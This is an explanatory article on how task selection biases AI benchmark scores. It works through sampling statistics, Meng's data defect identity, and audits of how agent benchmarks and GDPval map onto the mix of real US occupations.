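# Representative task sampling as a correction for selection bias in AI evaluation

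## How task selection distorts a test, and what random sampling fixes

Representative task sampling is a way of building tests for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The test builder first defines the body of work that a score should describe, such as everything US accountants do on a computer, and then draws tasks from it so that the test has the same mix. The idea comes from survey statistics, where a pollster estimates a country's political views by questioning a random sample of its voters. Few AI tests have been built this way. The usual test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its builders tend to choose tasks that they can grade and that current models do poorly on.

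A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's tasks. A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks scores 60%, but the same model could have scored differently if somebody had picked other tasks. People still read such scores as facts about the model in general, and use them to judge which jobs AI can do and where it remains weak. Several research groups have tried to tie the score to something more definite by taking tasks from particular occupations, completed freelance projects, surveys of job tasks, software repositories or logs of AI use.

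### The terms

The *task population* is the full set of tasks that a score should describe. The *sampling frame* is the list or source from which the test tasks come. The two rarely match. For example, a frame built from an accounting firm's file server leaves out work the accountants handle by phone. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when a task's chance of entering the test depends on how well models do on it.

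A *representative sample* is a set of tasks whose mix matches the population on the features that matter, by design or after weighting. A *probability sample* meets a stricter condition, that every unit in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) states this condition as the foundation for valid inference. The chances need not be equal. A task's *weight* is its share of the final score. A task that had a one-in-ten chance of entering the test stands for ten tasks like it, so it should weigh ten times as much as a task that was certain to enter. With such weights, the average is right over repeated draws, even if the tester deliberately oversampled hard tasks.

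A *capability profile* is a model's success rates across kinds of task. Researchers call a profile *jagged* when the rates differ widely in ways that human skill would not predict. For example, a model might pass a bar exam but miscount the pages of a contract.

### Choosing tasks by their results

Three ways of selecting tasks are common in AI testing, and each has a legitimate use. *Failure hunting* means searching for and reporting tasks that a model gets wrong, which developers need to do to find faults. *Showcase selection* means reporting the tasks or runs on which a model does well, which companies do to show that something is possible. *Adversarial filtering* means removing the tasks that a reference model already solves, which benchmark builders do because a test on which every model scores 98% cannot rank them. The resulting scores are misleading when people read them as success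 rates on ordinary work.

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a current example of filtering. It tests 42 models as AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with tools, on 233 tasks from 22 existing benchmarks. The researchers first dropped every task for which they could not define a required output or a reliable scorer. To filter for difficulty, they ran Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, three times on each single-step task and removed the tasks it solved every time. Where a source benchmark labelled its tasks by difficulty, they kept only the medium and hard ones. Finally, they picked tasks by hand to preserve each source benchmark's category structure. This last step makes the set representative of the 22 benchmarks, but not necessarily of anyone's work.

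A filter of this kind removes tasks partly by luck. If a model solves a task 86% of the time, it has more than a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in three tries, and the task then stays in. In the final results, Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.8% on the 20 text-only single-step tasks that had survived its own filter, so it could solve most of the tasks the filter kept.

The ranking of models also depends on how the groups of tasks are weighted. Liu and colleagues weight each group of text tasks by its size (20 single-step, 87 multi-step, and 55 multi-step with tools), which gives GPT-6.1 Sol an average of 81.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 79.6%. Opus 5.5 is ahead on the first two groups and behind on the last. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, which could well be closer to some offices' workloads, Opus 5.5 leads by 87.9% to 87.5%. The test's construction gives no reason to prefer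 either set of weights, and Liu and colleagues warn that aggregate results may depend on the task mix.

### A worked example

Suppose a population of 1,000 tasks contains 700 routine, 250 moderate and 50 hard ones, and a model's success rates on these groups are 90%, 60% and 10%. The model solves 630 + 150 + 5 = 785 tasks, so its true success rate is 78.5%. A second model has the same success rates, and its errors are independent of the first model's within each group. One evaluator tests the second model only on the tasks the first one failed, and another tests it only on the tasks the first one solved.

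| Group | Tasks | Success rate of either model | Solved by the first model | Failed by the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 90% | 630 | 70 |
| Moderate | 250 | 60% | 150 | 100 |
| Hard | 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 78.5% | 785 | 215 |
| Second model's score | | 78.5% | 83.8% | 59.3% |

The two models are equally good, but the second scores 59% or 84% depending on whose list of tasks it gets. Hard items make up 21% of the failed tasks but only 5% of the population, which accounts for the low score. The failed tasks also include 70 routine ones on which the first model was unlucky. If the first model had an independent second try at its own 215 failures, it would also solve about 59% of them, so a published collection of failures is weaker evidence of what a model reliably cannot do than it seems.

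The three-tries filter from OmniStepBench would have a milder effect on this population. It would keep about 190 routine tasks, 196 moderate ones and nearly all the hard ones, and the second model would score about 67% on them. Real models' errors are less independent than the example assumes, because models share training data and weaknesses, so the second model would score below 59% on the tasks the first model failed and above 84% on the tasks it passed.

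If a tester instead picks 100 of the 1,000 tasks at random, the score will land within about 8 points of 78.5% in 95 out of 100 draws. This is not very precise, but the error isn't systematically high or low, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

### Why a larger test does not cure selection

It is natural to hope that a biased collection becomes harmless once it is big enough. Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly why it does not. Picture a table with one row for every task in the population. One column holds the outcome, for instance 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. A second column holds 1 if the task is in the test and 0 if it is not. The test score minus the true average equals the covariance of the two columns divided by *f*, the share of the population that the test includes. Since the second column has a standard deviation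 of √(f(1 − f)), the error can be rewritten as

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between the two columns and σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample whatever, random or not, and it leaves only three routes to a smaller error: less selection, a larger share of the population, or outcomes that vary less.

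When the tester draws tasks at random, ρ is zero on average, and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), where *N* is the number of tasks in the population. It therefore shrinks as the population grows, just fast enough that the error doesn't depend on the population's size. This is why a pollster needs no more respondents for a large country than for a small one. Meng compares it to tasting a well-stirred soup, where one spoonful is enough whatever the size of the pot. Without random sampling, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. The error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is ρ × √(N − 1), so for a given ρ it grows with the population.

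Suppose ρ is 0.029 in size, a correlation most researchers would dismiss, and the test includes 5% of the population. Then √(0.95/0.05) is about 4.36, and the error is about 0.13 standard deviations. For a pass-or-fail outcome with a true rate of 78.5%, that is roughly five percentage points. A random sample of only about 63 tasks would have the same typical error. In a population of 1,000, the 5% sample has 50 tasks, and this correlation makes it no less accurate than a typical random sample of that size, because chance alone produces correlations of about 0.03. In a population of 68,371, the 5% sample has about 3,400 tasks but is only about as accurate as a random sample of 63.

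Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated from a large survey that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, has the same mean squared error as one from a random sample of about 400. Meng writes of big data that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves," because the larger sample also produces an extremely narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

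Selecting tasks by their results distorts a test much more than this. In the worked example, the correlation between a task being on the first model's failure list and the second model solving it is about −0.24, and the 215 failed tasks give only as much information about the overall success rate as five tasks drawn at random. The 785 solved tasks make up most of the population but are only as informative as just under 60 random tasks. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies the same identity to machine-learning data and also warns that collecting more data from a biased source does not make up for poor quality.

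Nobody can compute the data defect correlation, ρ, from the test alone, because every task in the test has a 1 in the second column. Computing it takes outside knowledge of the truth, such as an election result. The formula also assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics of a large COVID-19 survey, points out that the formula does not directly apply when answers contain measurement error, and that a larger ρ need not then mean a larger sampling bias. Grading errors cause the same problem in AI tests, and sampling tasks at random does not fix them. Liu and colleagues found 143 cases in which an AI judge had given credit that the record of the run did not support, and reset those scores to zero.

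### A simulation with known truth

The 0.029 figure comes from a simulation that Kawano and colleagues published in September 2026 to show what happens when an evaluator treats a selected sample as a random one. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants talked with 21 language models and rated 68,371 responses from 1 to 100 for satisfaction. Because every response has a rating, the true averages are known. Participants saw several responses at a time and chose one to continue with. They rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1.

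Kawano and colleagues then drew 100 samples in which a chosen response was only 0.54 times as likely to be drawn as a rejected one. They estimated average satisfaction in 63 categories (each model crossed with three types of conversation) as if the samples were random. This is a weak form of failure hunting, like a company reviewing the conversations users complained about. With 5% of the responses sampled, the correlation between selection and rating had an absolute value of 0.029. By arithmetic from their figures, the overall average is three to four points too low on the 100-point scale. They set the strength of the selection themselves, and they note that the resulting bias matches that of a typical online opt-in survey panel.

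As the sample size increased, the bias stayed the same, but the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%. In Meng's formula, when the selection rule is fixed, a larger sample makes the factor √((1 − f)/f) smaller but ρ correspondingly larger, so their product stays the same. The interval still narrows, so it misses the true value more often.

The outcome here is user satisfaction, so the 0.029 does not carry over to task success on any benchmark. The mechanism does, and so does the difficulty of correcting the bias afterwards. An evaluator who knew that chosen responses entered the sample at 0.54 times the rate of the others could give them more weight and remove the bias. In practice, humans grade conversations because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's curiosity, and nobody knows the selection rates. An evaluator can model the selection but cannot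 confirm the model from the graded sample.

Adding AI predictions does not remove selection bias either. In a popular technique called prediction-powered inference, a cheap AI judge scores everything and a small set of human grades corrects the judge's errors. If the human grades come from a selected sample, the correction has the same selection bias. The AI judge that Kawano and colleagues used barely detected the difference that drove the bias. Its scores for chosen and rejected responses were about 5 points apart, while the participants' own ratings were about 28 apart.

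Selection bias is easier to fix in benchmarks, because the tester decides which tasks to run and can choose them at random. More elaborate methods use a statistical model to choose an informative subset of tasks and predict the full score from it. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, who found that none of these methods consistently beat the average score on a random subset when the model being tested was more accurate than the models whose results the predictions were based on. The newest models usually meet this condition.

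A random sample, however, represents only the tasks in its frame, the list it is drawn from. If the list in the worked example had left out the 50 hard tasks, perhaps because nobody could grade them, the estimate from a random sample of the remaining 950 would approach 82.1% as the sample grew, rather than the full set's 78.5%.

### Brunswik's representative design

Psychologists debated this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, whose first part had circulated since 1947, Brunswik (1956) complained of "double standards" because experimenters carefully sampled the people they tested but took very little care in sampling the objects and situations they presented. Results from such an experiment may hold for other people but not for other objects. Brunswik proposed sampling situations from the environment in which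 people live. He called this *representative design*, in contrast to the usual *systematic* design, in which the experimenter varies a few chosen factors. In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) describe two versions, randomly sampling stimuli from the environment and creating stimuli that preserve its properties, and report that the choice of design affects research findings.

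Brunswik also saw that a population has to be defined before anyone can sample it. In one study where the variable was object size, he observed that sizes in general hardly have a distribution, because one can measure any object, any part of an object or any gap between two objects. But the sizes of the things a particular person attends to do have a distribution, with a definite central tendency. Similarly, "all tasks" is not a population until somebody specifies whose tasks they are, where one task ends and the next begins, and how much each one counts.

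Whether work is counted in tasks or hours can by itself change a score substantially. Suppose that in the worked example a routine task takes one hour, a moderate one three hours and a hard one twenty. The model then succeeds on 78.5% of the work measured in tasks, but 48% measured in hours (1,180 of 2,450). Both figures are correct because they describe different populations.

He acknowledged that full representative design is "a formidable task in practice" and would ideally need research projects on a scale that experimental psychology had never seen. He expected hybrids of systematic and representative design to become more common in the near future, and several of the studies in the second part of his book were such hybrids. Most AI tests that sample real work are also hybrids.

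### Level and shape

A test can get the level of a score right but the shape of a capability profile wrong, or vice versa.

In the table, the second model's score on the first model's failures is 19 points too low, but its success rate within each difficulty group is still 90%, 60% or 10%. A tester who reported results by group would get these rates right, and could recover the overall score by weighting the groups at 70%, 25% and 5%. This depends on the two models' errors being independent within each group, and on the tester knowing each group's true share of tasks.

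Selection can also distort a model's profile while leaving its overall score correct, which is more troubling for claims about where AI is strong and weak. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are split evenly between writing and spreadsheet work, with the same mix of routine, moderate and hard tasks in each. The true success rate is 78.5% for both. Now suppose the writing tasks come from the first model's successes and the spreadsheet tasks from its failures, because people like to show off the successes and complain about the failures. The second model scores 84% on writing and 59% on spreadsheets, so its abilities look jagged. If the test contains writing and spreadsheet tasks in the ratio 785 to 215, the overall score is still 78.5%, and a check against the true overall rate would not detect the distortion.

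Random sampling prevents task selection from distorting both a model's overall success rate and its pattern of success across kinds of task, but measuring the pattern takes many more tasks because each kind must be measured separately. A random 100 from the worked example contains about five hard tasks, and a model that solves 10% of such tasks will fail all five more often than not, giving a measured success rate of zero. Kawano and colleagues handle categories with few tasks by statistical smoothing, which moves each noisy estimate towards the value suggested by the other categories. Item response models, which estimate task difficulty and model ability together, also extract more information from few tasks. Both methods rely on assumptions about how categories or tasks resemble one another, and these assumptions affect the estimates most where there are fewest tasks.

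## How far existing agent benchmarks are from the mix of real jobs

For US jobs, researchers usually define the task population with O\*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks and activities. It describes more than 900 occupations in roughly 20,000 task statements. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) closely examined 19 studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 had used O\*NET.

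In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford used the same database to compare 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. They included benchmarks in which the AI works step by step in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some tasks correspond to real work.

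### How the audit sorts tasks

Wang and colleagues first built two taxonomies from the database. The domain taxonomy divides 23 job families, such as management and legal work, into occupations and then into concrete tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. About 5,800 of the tasks involve a computer. The skill taxonomy describes activities that recur across jobs. It starts with four broad categories (information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output) and ends with 41 narrow ones, such as getting information.

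They then gave GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, the instructions for each benchmark task and the whole taxonomy, and prompted it to list every branch the task belonged to, so a single task can count in several job families. To save money, they drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost no new categories, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 assigned a valid domain to 91.2% of them and a valid skill to 95.5%.

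Wang and colleagues had people check a sample of the model's labels, but they describe the check in two conflicting ways. In the main text, they describe two annotators and 90 randomly chosen tasks, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. In the appendix, they describe three graduate students and 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Both accounts put agreement near 90%, but the graders were judging labels the model had already proposed, which probably produces more agreement than labelling from scratch would.

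Finally, they calculated coverage:

coverage = branches that at least one task maps to ÷ all branches in the taxonomy

The published domain figures are all multiples of 1/23, so a job family evidently counts as covered once a single task lands in it.

### Where the benchmark tasks cluster

Together the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain taxonomy (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills in the skill taxonomy (85.4%). GDPval, whose tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations, has the broadest coverage of any single benchmark, with 11 families and 24 skills. SWE-bench, a widely used test of fixing software bugs, covers three families. The audit included only nine projects from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of completed freelance work, so the five families they cover are weak evidence of the full index's coverage.

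Most of the tasks fall into computer and mathematical work. DeepLearning.AI, in its summary *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, gives 8,622 examples for that family, which is 45% of the 19,179 that Wang and colleagues counted across all families. (The total exceeds the number of sampled tasks, presumably because each task maps to about two families.) Three other families do most of their work on computers but get few tasks:

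| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The management figure is uncertain because DeepLearning.AI gives 676 examples, which would be 3.5%. The legal figure is also uncertain because it rests on only about 58 examples. If the model had wrongly added a legal label to 1% of the computing examples, it would have made more errors than that. A random check of 90 tasks would contain less than one legal task on average, so it cannot show whether the legal figure is right. Computing's share of examples would still exceed its share of jobs at any plausible error rate.

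Benchmark tasks also concentrate on a few skills, mainly getting information and working with computers, and rarely involve interacting with others. Wang and colleagues report that getting information accounts for 3.1% of employment and working with computers for 2.4%, and treat these low shares as a sign that the benchmarks are narrow. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they split each occupation's employment among 41 skills by each skill's importance to the job, and an even split would give every skill 2.4%. The low percentages do not mean that few people look up information or use computers at work.

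### How skewed, and against what

Wang and colleagues state that computer and mathematical occupations make up 7.6% of total US employment, and their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, says that 92.4% of employment lies outside programming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts the share at 3.4% in *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*, and it gave the same figure for May 2024, the year of the audit's data. The 7.6% may be a share of digital work only. Wang and colleagues did estimate the digital part of each occupational family's work, and the 5.2 million computing jobs would be 7.6% of about 68 million, a little under half of all jobs. If 45% of benchmark examples are in computing, the family is overrepresented about sixfold on their figure and thirteenfold on the official one.

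Employment is also only one possible target. A tester should weight each job family by its number of workers to estimate how many people's jobs AI could affect, or by workers multiplied by pay to estimate how much of the nation's payroll it could affect. By the figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), management has 7.2% of jobs but about 14.9% of pay, and computing has 3.4% of jobs but about 5.8% of pay. Weighting by pay reduces the share of large, poorly paid occupations. Eight of the ten largest occupations pay less than the average wage, including the largest, home health and personal care aides, with 4.3 million workers.

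A simplified example with three job families shows how much this choice matters. It uses DeepLearning.AI's figures for benchmark examples, jobs and pay. The agent's success rates are invented, at 80% for computing tasks, 60% for office tasks and 30% for management tasks.

| Job family | Success rate | Weight by benchmark examples | Weight by jobs | Weight by pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 80% | 69.1% | 15.1% | 20.4% |
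| Office and administrative support | 60% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 31.5% |
| Management | 30% | 5.4% | 32.0% | 48.1% |
| Overall score | | 72.2% | 53.4% | 49.7% |

The agent scores about 19 points higher on the benchmark mix than on the mix of jobs, while weighting by pay instead of jobs changes its score by less than four points. The job and pay weightings would differ more if the comparison included manual and care work, which has many jobs and low pay. Still, a test built today with either weighting would be much closer to the labour market than current benchmarks are.

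Both weightings have gaps. The official survey excludes the self-employed, including most freelancers, as well as private households and most of farming. Wang and colleagues also multiply employment by the median salary, which understates payroll wherever a few people earn far more than the rest. In management, for example, the mean hourly wage is $69.84 and the median is $60.83. To divide an occupation's weight among its tasks, a tester also needs to know how often people do each task and for how long.

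### What a coverage figure leaves out

One task is enough to cover a job family, so the 58 or so legal examples add as much to domain coverage as the 8,622 computing ones. Coverage also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides work. The same tasks that cover 85.4% of the 41 narrow skills cover all four broad categories. A benchmark builder could raise a test's coverage considerably by adding one task from each missing family, but this would barely change the mix of tasks.

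The sampling rule, which stops once new categories stop appearing, suits this measure but is less suitable for estimating each category's share of tasks. Three large benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain 68% of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the sampled ones, so the reported mix is closer to an average over benchmarks than to the mix of all their tasks. That average may well be more useful, because a benchmark with 20,000 near-identical tasks should not get 100 times the weight of one with 200, but the headline total of 72,342 tasks obscures this choice of weighting. Wang and colleagues replayed their stopping rule 500 times on reshuffled tasks and got stable results. However, the reshuffled tasks came from the same samples, so this test could not reveal categories that the samples had missed.

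A task in the right category is not necessarily realistic either, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. About 27% of the tasks need only one skill, and only 8.5% span more than three job families. The model assigned categories from the instructions alone, and a short instruction can match a job description without including the messy files, missing information and colleagues that the job involves. Some instructions also fit more than one category. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or programming.

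### How benchmark builders pick their tasks

Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark builders favour work with clear instructions and easily checked results, though they infer this from the pattern of existing benchmarks and did not ask the builders. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers construct benchmarks, gives some indirect support. For the review, 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. They assessed construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability that the test claims to measure.

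Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used convenience sampling, which means taking tasks from a source that was at hand. Only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws at random from each subgroup of tasks. They illustrate the risk of convenience sampling with mathematics questions from AIME, a US competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions does not predict how it would do with larger numbers.

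These percentages are rough. Elsewhere in the paper, Bean and colleagues describe the 27.0% as additional to 12.3% that used only convenience sampling, which would make the total 39.3%. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their answers about the sampling method overlapped by only 37.8% on average, the second-lowest figure among 30 questions. They agreed far more on simpler questions, such as whether the benchmark was publicly available (95%). The low agreement on sampling may be partly because papers often describe it too vaguely to classify. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

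Even the 17.1% may not be representative samples of work, because the sampling frame may be something like a database of scientific papers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, so earlier builders' choices carry over into later tests.

### The effect on a capability profile

Weighting can correct the overall score only if every job family has some tasks. In the three-family case, the 12,484 examples weighted by jobs would give about as precise a score as 4,100 examples drawn in proportion to jobs, if the examples were independent and each family's examples were a random sample of its work. The second condition is harder to meet, because a builder who keeps only legal tasks with a checkable answer may end up with the easier part of legal work, which weighting cannot fix.

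The shape of a profile is affected more. If the 58 legal examples were separate tasks drawn at random, a measured success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with one point for computing. Success rates can't be measured for the ten families without any tasks.

Wang and colleagues ran into the same lack of data when they used recorded agent runs to estimate how complex a task agents can complete in each domain, measured by the number of steps in the workflow. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer, so there was little data on longer ones. The runs also came from different agents on different benchmarks. The few comparisons that held the test constant were mostly about coding, which is already the best-measured part of the profile.

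The best argument for tolerating the skew toward programming is that programming helps with other work. An agent that writes good code can clean a payroll file or build a financial model. Wang and colleagues accept that better software skills could speed up work in many domains, but add that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to those domains. A manager deciding which of two projects to cancel has unclear goals and may not learn for months whether the choice was right, while a bug-fixing test has a clear goal and a quick result.

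Carry-over could also hold in a weaker sense, in that models that are better at coding may usually be better at other work too. Coding scores would then usually rank models correctly for that work, but they wouldn't show how often the models succeed at it. Even with a perfect correlation across models, a model that solves 80% of coding tasks might solve 70% of legal tasks or 20%. To find out which, researchers have to run the same models on properly sampled tasks from both fields.

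## GDPval: tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests AI models on work from 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, software developers and concierges (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2026). Each of its 1,320 tasks consists of a request, usually with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a piece of work that a professional produced in response. Graders from the same occupation compare that work with a model's. OpenAI has published a "gold subset" of 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the win rates below come from that subset.

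### How OpenAI chose the occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). By their figures, these sectors together make up 75.7% of GDP. Construction, education and transport are among the sectors below the 5% threshold, and the 44 occupations include no teachers. They set the threshold because they could not afford to collect tasks from every industry, and they plan to add more.

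Within each sector, GDPval selected the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Many occupations exist in every industry, so it assigned each one to the sector that employs most of its workers. General and operations managers therefore fall under retail, and customer service representatives under finance. Retail has only four occupations on the list, so the total is 44 rather than 45.

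Ranking occupations within sectors produced very uneven thresholds for inclusion. Project management specialists, fifth in professional services, earn a total of $108.8 billion a year, and any digital occupation in that sector with slightly lower total earnings was excluded. Concierges, fifth in real estate, earn $1.8 billion.

To decide which occupations were digital, Patwardhan and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each O\*NET task was mainly manual or physical work, or mainly digital or knowledge work. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital or knowledge work, weighted by O\*NET's survey ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency. Some decisions were close. Counter and rental clerks scored 63.9%, and each of the ten tasks that GPT-4o labelled digital carries at least 5.7% of the weight, so relabelling any one of them would have excluded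 the occupation. One of the ten is advising customers on the use and care of merchandise, which clerks often do in person.

Patwardhan and colleagues checked the measure against an established economic classification of work. Occupations with more digital tasks had more analytical and interpersonal content and less manual content. This supports the measure on average but doesn't settle the borderline cases. Registered nurses score 81%, so the "digital" label evidently covers much more than computer work. GDPval, however, only includes tasks that people do mainly on a computer, so it covers nurses' documents but not their bedside care.

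### Who wrote the tasks, and what they left out

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited the task writers through LinkedIn and direct outreach. Writers needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion, recognition and management responsibility. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. About one in ten applicants was accepted. The accepted writers had 14 years of experience on average, lived mostly in the US, the UK and Canada, and had worked for employers such as Goldman Sachs, Boeing and Massachusetts General Hospital. Each occupation had at least five writers. Because of this selection, the tasks probably underrepresent the work of beginners and average performers, and the model's work is compared with that of unusually good professionals.

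The writers built tasks from work they had done in their jobs and then mapped them to O\*NET's list of tasks for the occupation. They therefore chose what entered the test, and the mapping only shows what they covered. If OpenAI had instead drawn O\*NET tasks at random and asked a professional for an example of each, chance would have determined the selection. The gold subset covers 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities but only 208 of 1,470 occupational tasks, or 14%. A set of 220 tasks could hardly cover all 1,470, but which ones it covers depends on what the writers thought to submit and were free to share.

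Patwardhan and colleagues told the professionals to leave out personal, confidential and proprietary material, and to replace anything that slipped through with fictional data. The paper's stated scope also excludes tasks that require a lot of tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Such tasks may well make up most of a manager's or social worker's job.

OpenAI models then screened every submission and flagged tasks that people would not do mainly on a computer, tasks without files, and tasks that looked too simple, such as those that take five minutes. The writers could overrule the models. Each task then had at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer came from the same occupation as the writer and checked that a colleague could do the task with the context provided. Writers revised their tasks until the reviewers were satisfied.

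Two of these requirements bias the test in opposite directions. Removing very short tasks makes it harder than an ordinary working week, because models do best on short tasks. Requiring enough context makes it easier, because models do better with full instructions. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. No step removed tasks because a model could already solve them, so GDPval avoids the adversarial filtering that skews many other benchmarks.

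Experts in each occupation also rated the finished tasks from 1 to 5. These are the figures for the full set:

| | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 3.20 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Representativeness | 4.43 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Overall quality | 4.55 | 4.56 | 2 to 5 |
| Hours to complete | 8.63 | 4 | 0.25 to 605 |

The difficulty rating suggests that the tasks are of middling difficulty and weren't chosen to be extreme. The representativeness rating is high, but it applies to each task separately. Accountants could give each of thirty tax returns a 5, and the set would still contain no audits. The reviewers had also sent tasks back for revision until they judged them representative, so high ratings were likely.

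### Why this is a quota sample

Statisticians would call GDPval a quota sample, in which the tester fixes how many units each category must have and fills the places by judgement or convenience. OpenAI's quota was 30 tasks per occupation. It is not a probability sample, because nobody has a list of everything that accountants, for example, do on a computer, or knows how likely a given accountant was to apply, pass the screening and submit a particular piece of work.

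A margin of error calculated from the number of tasks therefore doesn't account for how people who answer a LinkedIn advertisement, and the work they are proud enough to submit, may differ from other professionals and their work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, carefully describes GDPval as "well-specified tasks drawn from selected real-world occupations".

Researchers could in principle build a probability sample by drawing workers at random from an occupation, recording what each was working on at random moments, and writing tasks from those records. They would need employers' permission at every step, and many would refuse, so the sample would again depend on who agreed. GDPval's quotas at least guarantee that the test includes legal work, nursing paperwork and sales reports, which most benchmarks miss.

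### Thirty tasks for every occupation

GDPval has the same number of tasks for each occupation, so a plain average over the tasks does not weight occupations by their size in the economy. The table below compares each sector's share of the tasks with its share of the roughly $3 trillion in total wages that Patwardhan and colleagues list for the 44 occupations.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Wages of its GDPval occupations | Share of GDPval tasks | Share of wages |
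|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | $62 billion | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | 11.4% | 6.6% |
| Professional services | 8.1% | $741 billion | 11.4% | 24.8% |
| Health care | 7.6% | $586 billion | 11.4% | 19.6% |
| Finance | 7.4% | $407 billion | 11.4% | 13.6% |
| Retail | 6.3% | $583 billion | 9.1% | 19.5% |
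| Wholesale | 5.8% | $259 billion | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | 11.4% | 1.2% |

GDPval gives registered nurses and concierges equal weight, although nurses earn $323.05 billion in total, about 180 times the $1.80 billion that concierges earn. Suppose a model wins or ties on 30% of nursing tasks and 80% of concierge tasks (both rates are invented). Its average across the two occupations is 55% with equal weights and 30.3% when weighted by total wages. If it scores 50% in each of the other 42 occupations, its overall score is 50.2% with equal weights and 47.9% with wage weights. Improving by ten points on nursing alone would raise the equal-weight score by 0.2 points and the wage-weighted score by 1.1.

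Reweighting the tasks by wages might not change the headline result much. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the strongest models came close to the human experts in government, retail and wholesale, and these three sectors account for 32% of both the tasks and the wages. Patterns within sectors could matter more, because general and operations managers alone earn 16% of all the wages.

Weighting by wages would also make the score much less precise. In the gold subset, those managers' five tasks would determine 16% of the score. The 220 wage-weighted tasks would be equivalent to about 80 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample. Wage weights would also apply each occupation's result to work that the tasks leave out. GDPval's nursing score would represent the whole $323 billion, including pay for the hours nurses spend with patients.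 A test designed for wage weighting from the start would have many more tasks for managers and nurses than for concierges.

### Grading against a human expert

For each comparison, an expert from the occupation sees the request and reference files and ranks unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional and one by a model. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. A model's win rate is how often graders prefer its work to the professional's, and ties can count as half a win, as a full win or not at all. Epoch AI publishes separate charts for wins alone and for wins plus ties.

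The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not alter the style or content, so graders may sometimes have guessed the source.

To measure agreement between graders, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value *H*: 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is

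agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two experts who judged the same piece of work agreed 70.8% of the time on this measure, compared with the 50% expected by chance. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which uses GPT-5 and a scoring guide written by experts. It agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, so its margin above chance was about three quarters of theirs.

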